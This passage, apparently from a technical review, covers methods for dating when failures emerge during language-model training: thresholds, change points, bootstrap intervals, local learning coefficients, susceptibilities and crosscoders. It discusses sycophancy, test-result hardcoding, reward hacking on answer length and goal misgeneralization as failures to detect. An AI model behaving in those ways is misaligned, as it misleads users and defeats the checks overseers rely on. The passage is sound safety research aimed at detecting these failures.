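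A fixed threshold can mean different things on different tests. Reblitz-Richardson dated four kinds of information inside OLMo 2 1B by the first checkpoint at which a classifier reached 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For morally loaded words, accuracy eventually levelled off at 96%, so 70% was less than halfway from guessing to the final level. For moral meaning spread over several words, it levelled off at 77%, so 70% was about three-quarters of the way. The order of the four onsets also matched how well a classifier could do from word counts alone. The dates may therefore reflect the difficulty of the tests as much as the order in which the model learned.

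Dating a failure's onset to the checkpoint where it reaches half its final level corrects for differences in how common failures eventually become. But researchers can apply this rule only after training has finished, and the final level may be a poor reference if post-training suppresses the failure. The rule can also date a failure that never becomes common, such as one that rises from 0 to 2%. Liu and colleagues' study of abilities gives another reason not to rely on this rule alone, because the order of learning was much less consistent across models under relative thresholds.

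### Fitted change points

A change-point method looks for a break in the whole series of scores without a preset level. Let $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ be the scores at $n$ checkpoints. The method divides them into segments, replaces each segment by its average, and chooses the splits that minimize

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\;\sum_{i=c_k+1}^{c_{k+1}} \left(s_i - \bar{s}_k\right)^2 + \lambda K,$$

where $K$ is the number of splits, split $k$ falls just after checkpoint $c_k$ (with $c_0=0$ and $c_{K+1}=n$), and $\bar{s}_k$ is the average of segment $k$. Every extra split reduces the squared error, so the penalty $\lambda$ is there to stop the method from splitting at each bit of noise. A common choice makes $\lambda$ proportional to the variance of the noise times the logarithm of $n$.

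If eight checkpoints have failure rates of 2, 4, 3, 3, 29, 31, 30 and 30%, the squared error without a split is 1,462. Splitting after the fourth checkpoint reduces it to 4. With a penalty of 150, the method makes only that split.

If the rates instead rise steadily, from 0 to 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35%, the same split reduces the squared error from 1,050 to 250. With the same penalty, the method again reports one change after the fourth checkpoint. A change point alone is therefore not evidence of a sudden change. Researchers should check whether a straight line or a logistic curve fits the scores better.

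A single odd score can also produce a change point. *The Ignition Index* (2026) measured how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer to the next in 19 checkpoints of Pythia 410M, then applied a standard change-point algorithm called PELT to the scores. The algorithm put a change at step 256, where the average rose from about 40 to 66. But the score at step 1,000 was close to 300, which the paper calls a likely artefact of curve fitting. Without that checkpoint, the later average would also be about 40.

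Detecting a failure during training is harder than dating it afterwards, because later checkpoints are not yet available. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tried three standard alarms on training runs in which the quality of a network's internal representations was known to decline. Even the best combinations, picked afterwards, caught only 9 of 26 declines within ten passes through the data, and they also went off in some runs with no decline.

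Alarms can also go off early simply because their initial measurement window has ended. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) studied networks that memorize their training examples and only much later begin to solve new ones. Its alarm went off when a measure rose three standard deviations above its average over an initial window. For one measure, the alarm came before the network began to generalize in all 15 runs of a simple network. In 14 of them, however, it went off as soon as the window closed, so the window's length determined the date. It went off similarly early in all five runs where the network never learned to generalize. A rule for dating failures needs the same check on a model or behaviour where no change should occur.

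### How the rule can create or remove a coincidence

Suppose two failures both rise from 0 to 100% along logistic curves with a midpoint of 10 billion tokens. Failure A has a width of 1 billion tokens and failure B a width of 4 billion. A curve of this kind reaches the level $q$ at

$$t_q = m + w \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At 50% the logarithm is zero, so both failures begin at 10 billion tokens. At 10% it is about $-2.2$, so A begins at 7.8 billion and B at 1.2 billion. The table gives the onset dates, in billions of tokens, for noise-free scores and closely spaced checkpoints.

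| Rule | Failure A | Failure B | Lag from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly above a 2% control, 100 prompts | 7.7 | 0.7 | −7.0 |
| Significantly above a 2% control, 1,000 prompts | 6.7 | Already present at 0 | At least 6.7 in B's favour |
| Fixed threshold of 10% | 7.8 | 1.2 | −6.6 |
| Fixed threshold of 50%, or half of the final level | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold of 90% | 12.2 | 18.8 | +6.6 |
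| One change point, checkpoints from 0 to 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| One change point, checkpoints from 0 to 40 | 10.1 | 11.8 | +1.7 |

B comes first, second or at the same time, depending on the rule. Even changing how many later checkpoints are included moves the change points apart. A researcher who tried all seven rows could publish only the most interesting result, so it is better to fix the rule before looking at the scores. Giving the dates at 10%, 50% and 90% also helps. If two failures coincide at all three levels, their whole curves match, which is much harder to explain by the choice of rule.

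### Intervals for the onset and the lag

An onset date needs an interval because a different set of prompts would have given a somewhat different date. The bootstrap estimates this variation by resampling the prompts. For a test with 240 prompts, it draws 240 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the score at every checkpoint, refits the curve and dates the onset again. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the dates form the interval. Each draw must include a prompt's results from all checkpoints, because a prompt that provokes the failure at one checkpoint will often do so at the next.

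For the lag, the computer dates both failures in each round and subtracts:

$$D^{(j)} = t_B^{(j)} - t_A^{(j)}, \qquad j = 1, \ldots, 2000.$$

The middle 95% of these differences form the interval for the lag. If both tests use the same prompts, each round should draw one set of prompts and use it for both tests. In some rounds a failure may never reach the threshold, and researchers should report how often this happens instead of dropping those rounds.

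The lag between two onsets needs its own interval, because the onsets' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the lag excludes zero. Suppose A begins at 10 ± 2 billion tokens and B at 13 ± 2, with independent errors. The two intervals overlap, but the lag is 3 ± 2.8, which excludes zero. To support co-emergence, the whole interval for the lag should lie within a margin chosen in advance, say 5 billion tokens either side of zero. Including zero is not enough, because an interval from −40 to +60 billion tokens includes zero but is also consistent with a long lag in either direction.

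The bootstrap over prompts does not include the uncertainty from the gap between checkpoints, so researchers have to add it. Baherwani and colleagues dated an ability to the midpoint between the first checkpoint that had it and the one before. This is a sensible single date, but it can be wrong by half the gap. The bootstrap also leaves out chance differences between training runs, as Huang and Cai point out about their own intervals. When Baherwani and colleagues tested ten Pythia runs of each size, the same ability appeared at widely different points, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared.

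The test alone can make an onset date very uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson got very different dates for moral meaning across several words from four runs on the same model and checkpoints. The runs differed only in the seed, which determined which examples trained the classifier and which tested it.

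## The local learning coefficient and the division of training into stages

A behavioural test can show when a failure emerged only if someone thought to test for it. Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) from a checkpoint's parameters and its loss, so they do not have to choose which failures to test for. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

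*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the LLC to divide the training of a small language model into five stages. If larger models also develop in stages, the boundaries between stages would be an obvious place to look for two failures that begin together. An earlier preprint made a stronger claim in its title, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The published version replaced "Drives" with "and", and its abstract calls the evidence suggestive.

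### Flat directions in the loss landscape

The loss landscape is the loss plotted as height above a map with one direction for every parameter. Training moves the model downhill, ideally to the bottom of a valley. From there, the loss rises quickly in some directions, very slowly in others, and not at all in others still. The landscape is degenerate at a point if some small changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged.

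When a network has redundant parameters, some of them can often change without affecting its predictions. Suppose a network uses two parameters, $a$ and $b$, only through their product $ab$, and the best value of the product is zero. If $a$ is zero, $b$ can take any value and the predictions stay the same.

The LLC measures degeneracy by volume. Let $\theta^*$ be a local minimum, a parameter setting with no lower loss nearby, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds $L(\theta^*)$ by at most $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

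$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and $c$ is a constant. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number, and the logarithmic factor disappears when $m = 1$.

If a model has a single parameter $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the loss is at most $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the volume is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the LLC is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, the volume is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. A lower LLC means more degeneracy, so the volume shrinks more slowly as $\epsilon$ falls. Lowering $\epsilon$ 10,000-fold shrinks the volume 100-fold for $w^2$ but only 10-fold for $w^4$, which is flatter near its minimum.

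Steepness alone does not change the LLC. The interval where the loss stays below a given threshold is a tenth as wide for $100w^2$ as for $w^2$, but both intervals shrink at the same rate as the threshold falls, so the LLC is 1/2 in both cases. This is why Hoogland and colleagues warn against thinking of the LLC as the width of a valley.

The LLC measures a model's complexity in the sense that, with many parameters, it behaves somewhat like half the number of parameters in use. If the loss is a sum of squares, each parameter adds 1/2. A parameter that enters as a fourth power adds 1/4, and one that the model doesn't use adds nothing. The redundant pair above, with a loss of $a^2b^2$, has an LLC of 1/2, compared with 1 for two independent squared parameters.

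### Estimating the LLC of a checkpoint

Exact values are out of reach for language models. Even for much simpler ones, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes, finding the exact value generally takes mathematics specific to the model. Researchers instead sample parameter settings around a checkpoint and see how much worse they are on average. The usual estimate is

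$$\hat\lambda(\theta^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(\theta)] - L_n(\theta^*)\bigr),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. The expectation covers settings $\theta$ drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-n\beta L_n(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and the localization strength $\gamma$ keeps the samples near the checkpoint.

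The one-parameter valleys show why this works. If we set $n\beta$ to 1,000 and ignore the pull towards the checkpoint, the samples have an average loss of 0.0005 in the $w^2$ valley and 0.00025 in the $w^4$ valley. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 1/2 and 1/4, the same values the volume definition gives.

The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

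1. Copy the checkpoint's parameters.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient on a random batch of text.
3. Move the copy a small step towards lower loss, pull it slightly back towards the checkpoint, and add random noise to every parameter.
4. Record the batch loss, and repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times.
5. Run several such chains, average the recorded losses, subtract the checkpoint's own loss and multiply by $n\beta$.

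With step size $\eta$ and batch loss $L_B$, one move is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta}{2}\Bigl(n\beta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_k) + \gamma(\theta_k-\theta^*)\Bigr) + \mathcal{N}(0,\eta).$$

If the valley is very degenerate, the noise can move the copy far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

Each of these settings needs tuning. If the steps are too small, the average doesn't settle before the chain ends. If the gradient term is too large, the values diverge. If the pull is too weak, the copy moves to a region with lower loss than the checkpoint's own, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative. Settings that work on the final model may still fail on earlier checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues recommend plotting the running estimate for each chain, which shows all of these problems.

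For their language model, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps with batches of 100 text sequences. The suggested value from theory is $\beta = 1/\log n$, but with a large $n$ this requires tiny steps. They therefore used the batch size in place of $n$, which made $n\beta$ equal to $100/\log 100$, or about 22. They also reset the random seed at every checkpoint so that the batches and noise were the same each time. This smoothed the curve without changing its overall shape.

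The estimates took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with about 6 hours for training the model. Estimates for repeat runs of the model used fewer chains, which reduced the compute needed to about the same as for training.

A more basic problem is that the LLC applies only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, showed that on a slope with no minimum, the standard estimate is negative because the samples drift downhill to a lower loss than the checkpoint's. Cai then trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits and compared several estimates on the same samples. The table gives averages over the five networks, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

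| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, relative to the checkpoint's own loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Relative to the lowest loss met while sampling | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Relative to the lowest loss met around the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| From the spread of the losses, corrected for batch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The standard estimate rises from epoch 40 to epoch 100, while the two estimates with other reference losses fall. Cai's own estimate, which needs no reference loss, falls to a low point at around epoch 40 and then rises. However, it depends on how far the samples range, and Cai doesn't present it as a true LLC. Stage boundaries come from the plateaus and turning points of such a curve, so the choice of estimate could shift or remove them.

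Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once the pull was strong enough, but they regard the reason as an open problem. A stronger pull reduces the error from a slope and also makes the estimate describe a smaller region.

### Why the theory predicts stages

The argument for stages comes from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single setting to reduce the loss. The learner updates these probabilities as examples arrive, so researchers can ask which region of parameter space holds most of the probability after $n$ examples.

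The weight of a region depends on its best loss $L$ and on how many settings come close to that loss. The best setting contributes a factor of $e^{-nL}$. Settings whose loss is worse by much more than $1/n$ contribute little, so the remaining factor is roughly the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the free energy of the region:

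$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda\log n .$$

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$, while the complexity term grows only with $\log n$. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore hold most of the probability when $n$ is small, but as $n$ grows, most of the probability eventually shifts to a more complex solution with a lower loss.

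Suppose the complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 10 higher. The two free energies are equal when

$$0.01\,n = 10\log n, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{n}{\log n} = 1{,}000,$$

which gives $n \approx 9{,}100$. The switch is fast because the probabilities depend exponentially on the free energy. If the smaller terms in the formula are ignored, the odds are about 19,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 8,000 examples. At 10,000 examples they are about 2,700 to 1 in favour of the complex one.

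A switch of this kind replaces one solution with another, so any two behaviours that belong only to the new solution would appear together and have a common origin. But the formula also allows changes with separate origins to happen close together. If a separate part of the model had a ratio of 1,050 instead of 1,000, it would switch at about 9,600 examples, and with checkpoints spaced 1,000 examples apart, both changes could first appear at the same checkpoint.

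Mathematicians have proved the free-energy formula for Bayesian learning under some technical conditions, but for ordinary training it is only an analogy. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, makes the same distinction. Gradient descent follows one path through the landscape, so it can't jump to a distant region when that region becomes more probable. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier experiments on small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. In those experiments, Bayesian learning and gradient descent both switched abruptly between solutions, and the estimated LLC changed at the switches. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the general connection between the two is still not understood.

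### The five stages of a small language model

In their main experiment, Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile. The model had two layers of eight attention heads each, without the feedforward layers that ordinary language models have. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and did most of the analysis on checkpoints 100 steps apart.

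They smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and measured its slope against the logarithm of training time. They marked a stage boundary wherever the slope fell to zero or reached a low point close enough to zero. After setting the boundaries, they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure that matched the stages.

| Stage | Steps | Tokens seen by the end | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|
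| LM1 | 0 to 900 | 0.09 billion | Predictions based on the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | 0.67 billion | Use of token positions; common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | 0.87 billion | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | 1.7 billion | Induction heads; better use of earlier text |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 5.1 billion | No significant change found |

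The evidence for LM1 is that the model's predictions came closest to simple two-token statistics at around step 900. To test whether the model used token positions, the researchers set its position information to zero. This had almost no effect on the loss until the end of LM1, and then raised it by increasing amounts. In LM3 and LM4, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token. During LM4, two heads in the second layer became induction heads, and the model began to predict late tokens in a text much better than early ones.

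The heads that later worked together in induction had already begun to share information in LM2. Neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed any sign of induction at that stage, so a behavioural test would have dated the start of this development too late.

The LLC fell during LM3, so by this measure the model became simpler while learning something new. The standard free-energy account, in which a more complex solution replaces a simpler one, doesn't explain this. The free-energy formula does favour the simpler of two solutions with equal loss, and *Patterning* (2026) uses this preference to describe how Bayesian learning chooses between equally accurate algorithms. But Hoogland and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have first settled on the more complex of two equally good solutions. They suggest that interactions between heads might explain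 the fall, and leave the question open.

The last stage covers two-thirds of the run, and nobody has said what happened in it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which studied the same five stages with other tools, still lists the main changes in that stage as undetermined.

#### How firm the boundaries are

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds, which supports the early boundaries. Late training was less regular, and LM5 split into further stages in three of the five runs. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from these splits because the estimates are noisy late in training. They also say that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for a near-zero slope, and whether the slope is taken against time or its logarithm.

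A one-layer version of the model shows how loosely a boundary can match a change in behaviour. Like the two-layer model, it learned two-token statistics and began to use positions at step 900. But its LLC had already turned at step 400 and fell until step 900, so the change came at its second boundary, rather than at the first as in the two-layer model. The researchers didn't look closely into why.

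They also trained a transformer of about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear relationship from a few examples in its input. The LLC again divided training into five stages, which were very similar across five seeds. The trace and largest values of the Hessian, which measure the ordinary curvature of the landscape, revealed only one of the four boundaries.

From step 40,000 to step 320,000, this second model also developed something like a failure, getting worse on unusually large inputs while it kept improving on typical ones. The LLC fell over the same period, and many weights in the model's normalization layers shrank to nearly zero. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this shrinkage explains part of the fall, since the model's output no longer depended on many of its parameters. They don't claim that the shrinkage made the model worse on large inputs.

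The researchers describe the two experiments as case studies and expect models with other designs or data to develop differently. Only large changes are likely to produce a plateau in the local learning coefficient curve, so a failure could appear mid-stage without showing on the curve. The researchers leave to future work whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in behaviour.

Even if the boundaries are right, two failures that begin in the same stage may begin far apart. LM4 lasted about 870 million tokens, which doubled the total amount of training. In LM2, the model learned both to use positions and to predict longer sequences, and the first ability is a prerequisite for the second.

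Published checkpoints may also be too far apart for this method. The first four stages took 1.7 billion tokens in total, less than the gap between two consecutive regular Pythia checkpoints. Stages in larger models might last longer.

### The LLC of one component or one kind of text

The LLC of a whole model reflects everything the model has learned. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduces two narrower versions. The weight-refined LLC varies only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head, and holds all others fixed. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the whole training mix. Researchers can combine the two to measure, for example, how complex one head is with respect to computer code.

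For a component with parameters $v$ and a kind of text $q$, the definition is

$$\lambda(\theta^*; v, q) = -\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V_{v,q}(\epsilon/2)}{V_{v,q}(\epsilon)},$$

where $V_{v,q}(\epsilon)$ is the volume of settings of that component alone whose loss on that text stays within $\epsilon$ of the checkpoint's. The refined LLC is thus the number of times the volume halves when the permitted loss halves. It can also be read as the number of extra bits needed to specify the component that much more precisely. The estimator changes very little: the sampler moves only the chosen parameters and draws its batches from the chosen text.

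Wang and colleagues applied this to the same two-layer model. The curves for its 16 heads were similar early in training and then separated. When they grouped the heads by the shapes of these curves, the groups matched the heads' functions, such as attending to the previous token or continuing a repeated sequence. In the second layer, heads with higher values had memorized a larger number of common token sequences, while heads with lower values followed simple rules such as matching brackets.

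The most relevant result for co-emergence concerns the two induction heads, which both formed in stage LM4 of the five-stage division. Their weight-refined LLCs on the full training mix were almost equal at the end of training, but on code from GitHub one head's LLC was clearly higher. When Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn, they found that that head mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The refined LLC curves also showed that the two heads began contributing to the use of earlier text at different times.

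The method can also point to unexpected structure. Wang and colleagues measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler kinds of token sequence. From LM3 onwards, the values fell for some heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second. This suggested that the two layers were beginning to process more complex sequences together, and other tests supported this.

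These estimates are more useful for comparison than as exact values. Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, so Wang and colleagues can't guarantee the values, although they have some reason to trust how the estimates rank the heads. Barez and colleagues add that refined LLCs require a lot of computation and have been demonstrated only on toy models.

### A proposal for comparing two failures

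Refined LLCs could in principle show whether two failures develop in the same parts of a model, but none of the studies discussed here has used them this way.

The two failures in the opening example were dropping a correct answer when the user objects and writing expected test results into a program. Researchers would collect text that shows each failure, along with control text that differs only in the final answer. The control would be the same conversation with the assistant keeping its answer for the first failure, and the same programming task with an honest solution for the second. The researchers would measure the loss only on the tokens of the final answer.

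At each checkpoint $\theta_t$ and for each component $v$, they would then compute

$$c_A(t) = \hat\lambda(\theta_t; v, q_A) - \hat\lambda(\theta_t; v, q_{A}'),$$

where $q_A$ is the text that shows failure A and $q_{A}'$ is its control, and do the same for failure B. Both curves should use the same sampler settings and random seeds. The researchers would fix a rule for dating a turn in the curves beforehand, and run ordinary behavioural tests on the same checkpoints.

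If $c_A$ and $c_B$ turned together in the same few heads and stayed flat in the others, a common origin would become more plausible. If they turned at the same time but in different heads, that would fit shared timing better than a common origin. If the curves for the control texts also turned, the most likely explanation would be a shared prerequisite, such as learning to follow a conversation.

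One weakness of this comparison is that a checkpoint may be close to a minimum for its training data but far from one for text that shows a failure, to which the model may assign a low probability. The sampler could then move towards making that text more probable and produce the negative values that Cai found on slopes. Another weakness is that the curves describe how the model predicts a failing answer, not how often it would give one.

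Post-training also makes LLCs harder to compare across checkpoints because it changes the loss. An LLC based on next-token loss isn't comparable with one based on reward, so researchers would have to use the same text and loss for checkpoints from before and during post-training.

This would also take a lot of computing time. Hoogland and colleagues found that the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. On that basis, their original procedure would take around 400,000 hours on the same type of processor for a model with 7 billion parameters, and separate estimates for each component or type of text would add to that. Using fewer chains and checkpoints would greatly reduce the total but make the onsets less precise.

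### Objections and later evidence

Critics have offered a simpler explanation of the five stages. One argued, in the discussion under Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024), that the stages are only roughly distinct and arise because some abilities depend on others. A model can't learn common three-token sequences until it uses positions, and an induction head is of little use until another head attends to the previous token. Each ability improves along an S-shaped curve once its prerequisites are in place. This explanation doesn't require the LLC, and it fits the measurements from LM2 to LM4 well. The LLC might still detect such changes, so the explanation isn't strictly a rival to the free-energy theory, but it makes the match between stages and abilities weak evidence for that theory.

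The same critic doubted that the method would work for the behaviours that matter most for safety, because these may involve a large share of a model's parameters and develop gradually, or through many small transitions that blur together when averaged. In that case, the LLC curve would show no plateau when sycophancy began, so researchers could not infer from a missing plateau that it had not begun. The refined LLC partly addresses this objection because it can detect changes that the whole-model curve averages away, but a failure spread thinly over every component would still be hard to detect. The critic did accept that the LLC could show researchers where to look if a run had a manageable number of transitions.

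The evidence is also almost entirely retrospective. Researchers saw the LLC change and then searched a finished run for something to match it, and with enough measurements to choose from, some match is likely. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened, which would be a much harder test.

#### Reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to studying a safety failure, though in a very small environment. It extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the best it could earn. Its main proof assumes that no outcome the agent can reach gives more reward than the best expected reward, which holds when the environment has no randomness.

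One test of the theory used a simulated mouse that moves around an 11-by-11 grid to find a piece of cheese. In 40% of training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse usually passed through three phases during training. It first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the corner, picking up the cheese if that was on a suitable route. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average local learning coefficient was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose rapidly at each change between phases.

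The middle phase is a simple case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. If training had stopped there, the agent would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. According to the theory, "go to the corner" is a simpler solution than "go to the cheese", so training can favour it until the agent has had enough experience.

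There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the LLC alone. Late in the final phase, the LLC fell gradually in every run although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The sequence of phases also depended on the training settings. When Elliott and colleagues reduced the penalty for slow routes, the agent skipped the middle phase in some settings.

They extend the argument to reward hacking in language models. A reward model trained on human preferences might learn that longer answers are better, because this is simpler than learning what makes an answer good. The language model would then learn to exploit the shortcut. This prediction follows from the theory if ordinary training resembles Bayesian learning closely enough, but they didn't test it on a language model.

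#### Large models

Work on larger models has mostly used estimators related to the LLC. *Math for AI safety* reports that such estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model. It says that stages have so far been tracked through training only in fairly small networks, and that validation is preliminary. None of the studies discussed here estimated the LLC of a large language model throughout training, or used it to date the onset of sycophancy, hallucination or reward hacking in a model of any size.

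## Other internal signs that a model has changed

The table lists four kinds of internal measurement, besides the LLC, that researchers can follow from checkpoint to checkpoint. A sudden change in any of them shows that something in the model has changed, but researchers can connect that change to a particular behaviour better with some measurements than with others.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out |
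|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | One checkpoint, one component, and a token in its context | How that component affects the prediction of that token |
| Crosscoder | The internal activity of several checkpoints on the same text | A shared list of features, with the strength of each at each checkpoint |
| Representation geometry | The internal activity of one checkpoint on thousands of texts | One or two numbers for how widely the activity spreads |
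| Gradient norm and adapter direction | The updates at closely spaced steps of fine-tuning | How strongly the data pushes on the parameters, and how sharply their path turns |

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how one component responds to a small shift in the training data that makes a particular token more common in a particular context. Researchers don't have to retrain the model to find it. They sample parameter settings around a checkpoint, much as they do for the LLC, and compute

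$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl[\phi_C(\theta),\; \ell_{xy}(\theta) - L(\theta)\bigr].$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in the average loss $L$ when only the parameters of component $C$ move, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after the text $x$. If changes to an attention head that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on $y$ even more, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. This means that the head helps to predict $y$. A positive susceptibility means that the head tends to make $y$ less likely.

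*Embryology of a Language Model* applied this to the small two-layer model with the five LLC stages. Each token in its context gets 16 numbers, one per head, and a plotting method places tokens with similar numbers close together on a map. For repeated sequences, the average susceptibilities stayed small until about step 2,000, rose slowly, and then rose quickly from some point before step 10,000. The usual score for induction heads changes mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000, so the susceptibilities were an earlier sign of the change.

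By step 9,000, the map also showed something nobody had been looking for: spaces that follow other spaces had split off into their own cluster, apparently because the model was learning to count them. The susceptibilities for spacing began to change at around step 1,000, about 1,000 steps before those for repeated sequences. Both changes began in the same LLC stage, so susceptibilities can separate two developments that the stages group together.

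Most of the variation, however, comes from a single pattern, unrelated to specific structures, in which all the heads support or oppose a token together. This pattern accounted for 99% of the variation at step 900 and still 95% at the end. The map looked much the same across four seeds, but different heads produced it, so researchers can't compare runs head by head.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to a somewhat larger model, Pythia 14M. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters. Asterisks that meant multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks that marked italics, while "will", "must" and "should" shared a cluster. About half of the clusters (259) matched features another method had found in Pythia 70M. The clusters also persisted in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but a new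 search in the larger models found only 241 to 358, possibly because sampling gets harder as the number of parameters grows. Gordon and colleagues studied only finished models, so they did not determine when the clusters formed during training.

Under their theory, two texts get similar susceptibilities if the model predicts them for similar reasons, but also if it hasn't yet learned what distinguishes them. Examples of sycophancy and reward hacking could therefore have similar susceptibilities early in training only because the model treats both as ordinary text.

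### Crosscoders

At each layer, a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognize, such as plural nouns. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 500 in the next. He et al. point out that matching features across dictionaries afterwards is error-prone, because dictionaries trained with different random seeds learn partly different features.

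A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_t E_t\,a_t(x) + b\Bigr), \qquad \hat a_t(x) = D_t f(x) + d_t.$$

The activations $a_t(x)$ from all checkpoints $t$ are encoded together into one set of features, and $\sigma$ sets all but a few of these to zero. The matrices $D_t$ then rebuild each checkpoint's activations from the same features. Column $i$ of $D_t$ is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and its length is the feature's strength at that checkpoint. Training these matrices pushes the length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help rebuild the activations, so a plot of the lengths across checkpoints shows when the feature appears.

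*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracked up to 98,304 features across 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form at around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly. At about the same time, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions.

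Ge and colleagues checked that length is a fair measure of a feature's strength by training simple classifiers to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the lengths, so longer features were easier to detect.

Features can give a different date from other signals for what looks like the same ability. In Pythia 6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Xu found induction heads in Pythia 1B by 6 billion tokens, or roughly step 3,000. The difference in model size may explain part of the gap, but a study that dated one failure by its heads and another by its features could easily find a false lag between them.

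To connect features to behaviour, Ge and colleagues then ranked them by their estimated effect on three simple language tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Removing a few tens of the top features was enough to disrupt the model's performance on a task, and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, made this connection the centre of their method. They studied three models of about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. For each one they picked four checkpoints at which accuracy or activations had shifted, and trained crosscoders on two or three at a time. For each feature $i$ they estimated the indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}_{i,t}$, which is how much the model's preference for the correct word would fall if the feature were set to zero at checkpoint $t$. They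 then computed each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i,t} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{i,t}|}{\sum_s |\mathrm{IE}_{i,s}|}.$$

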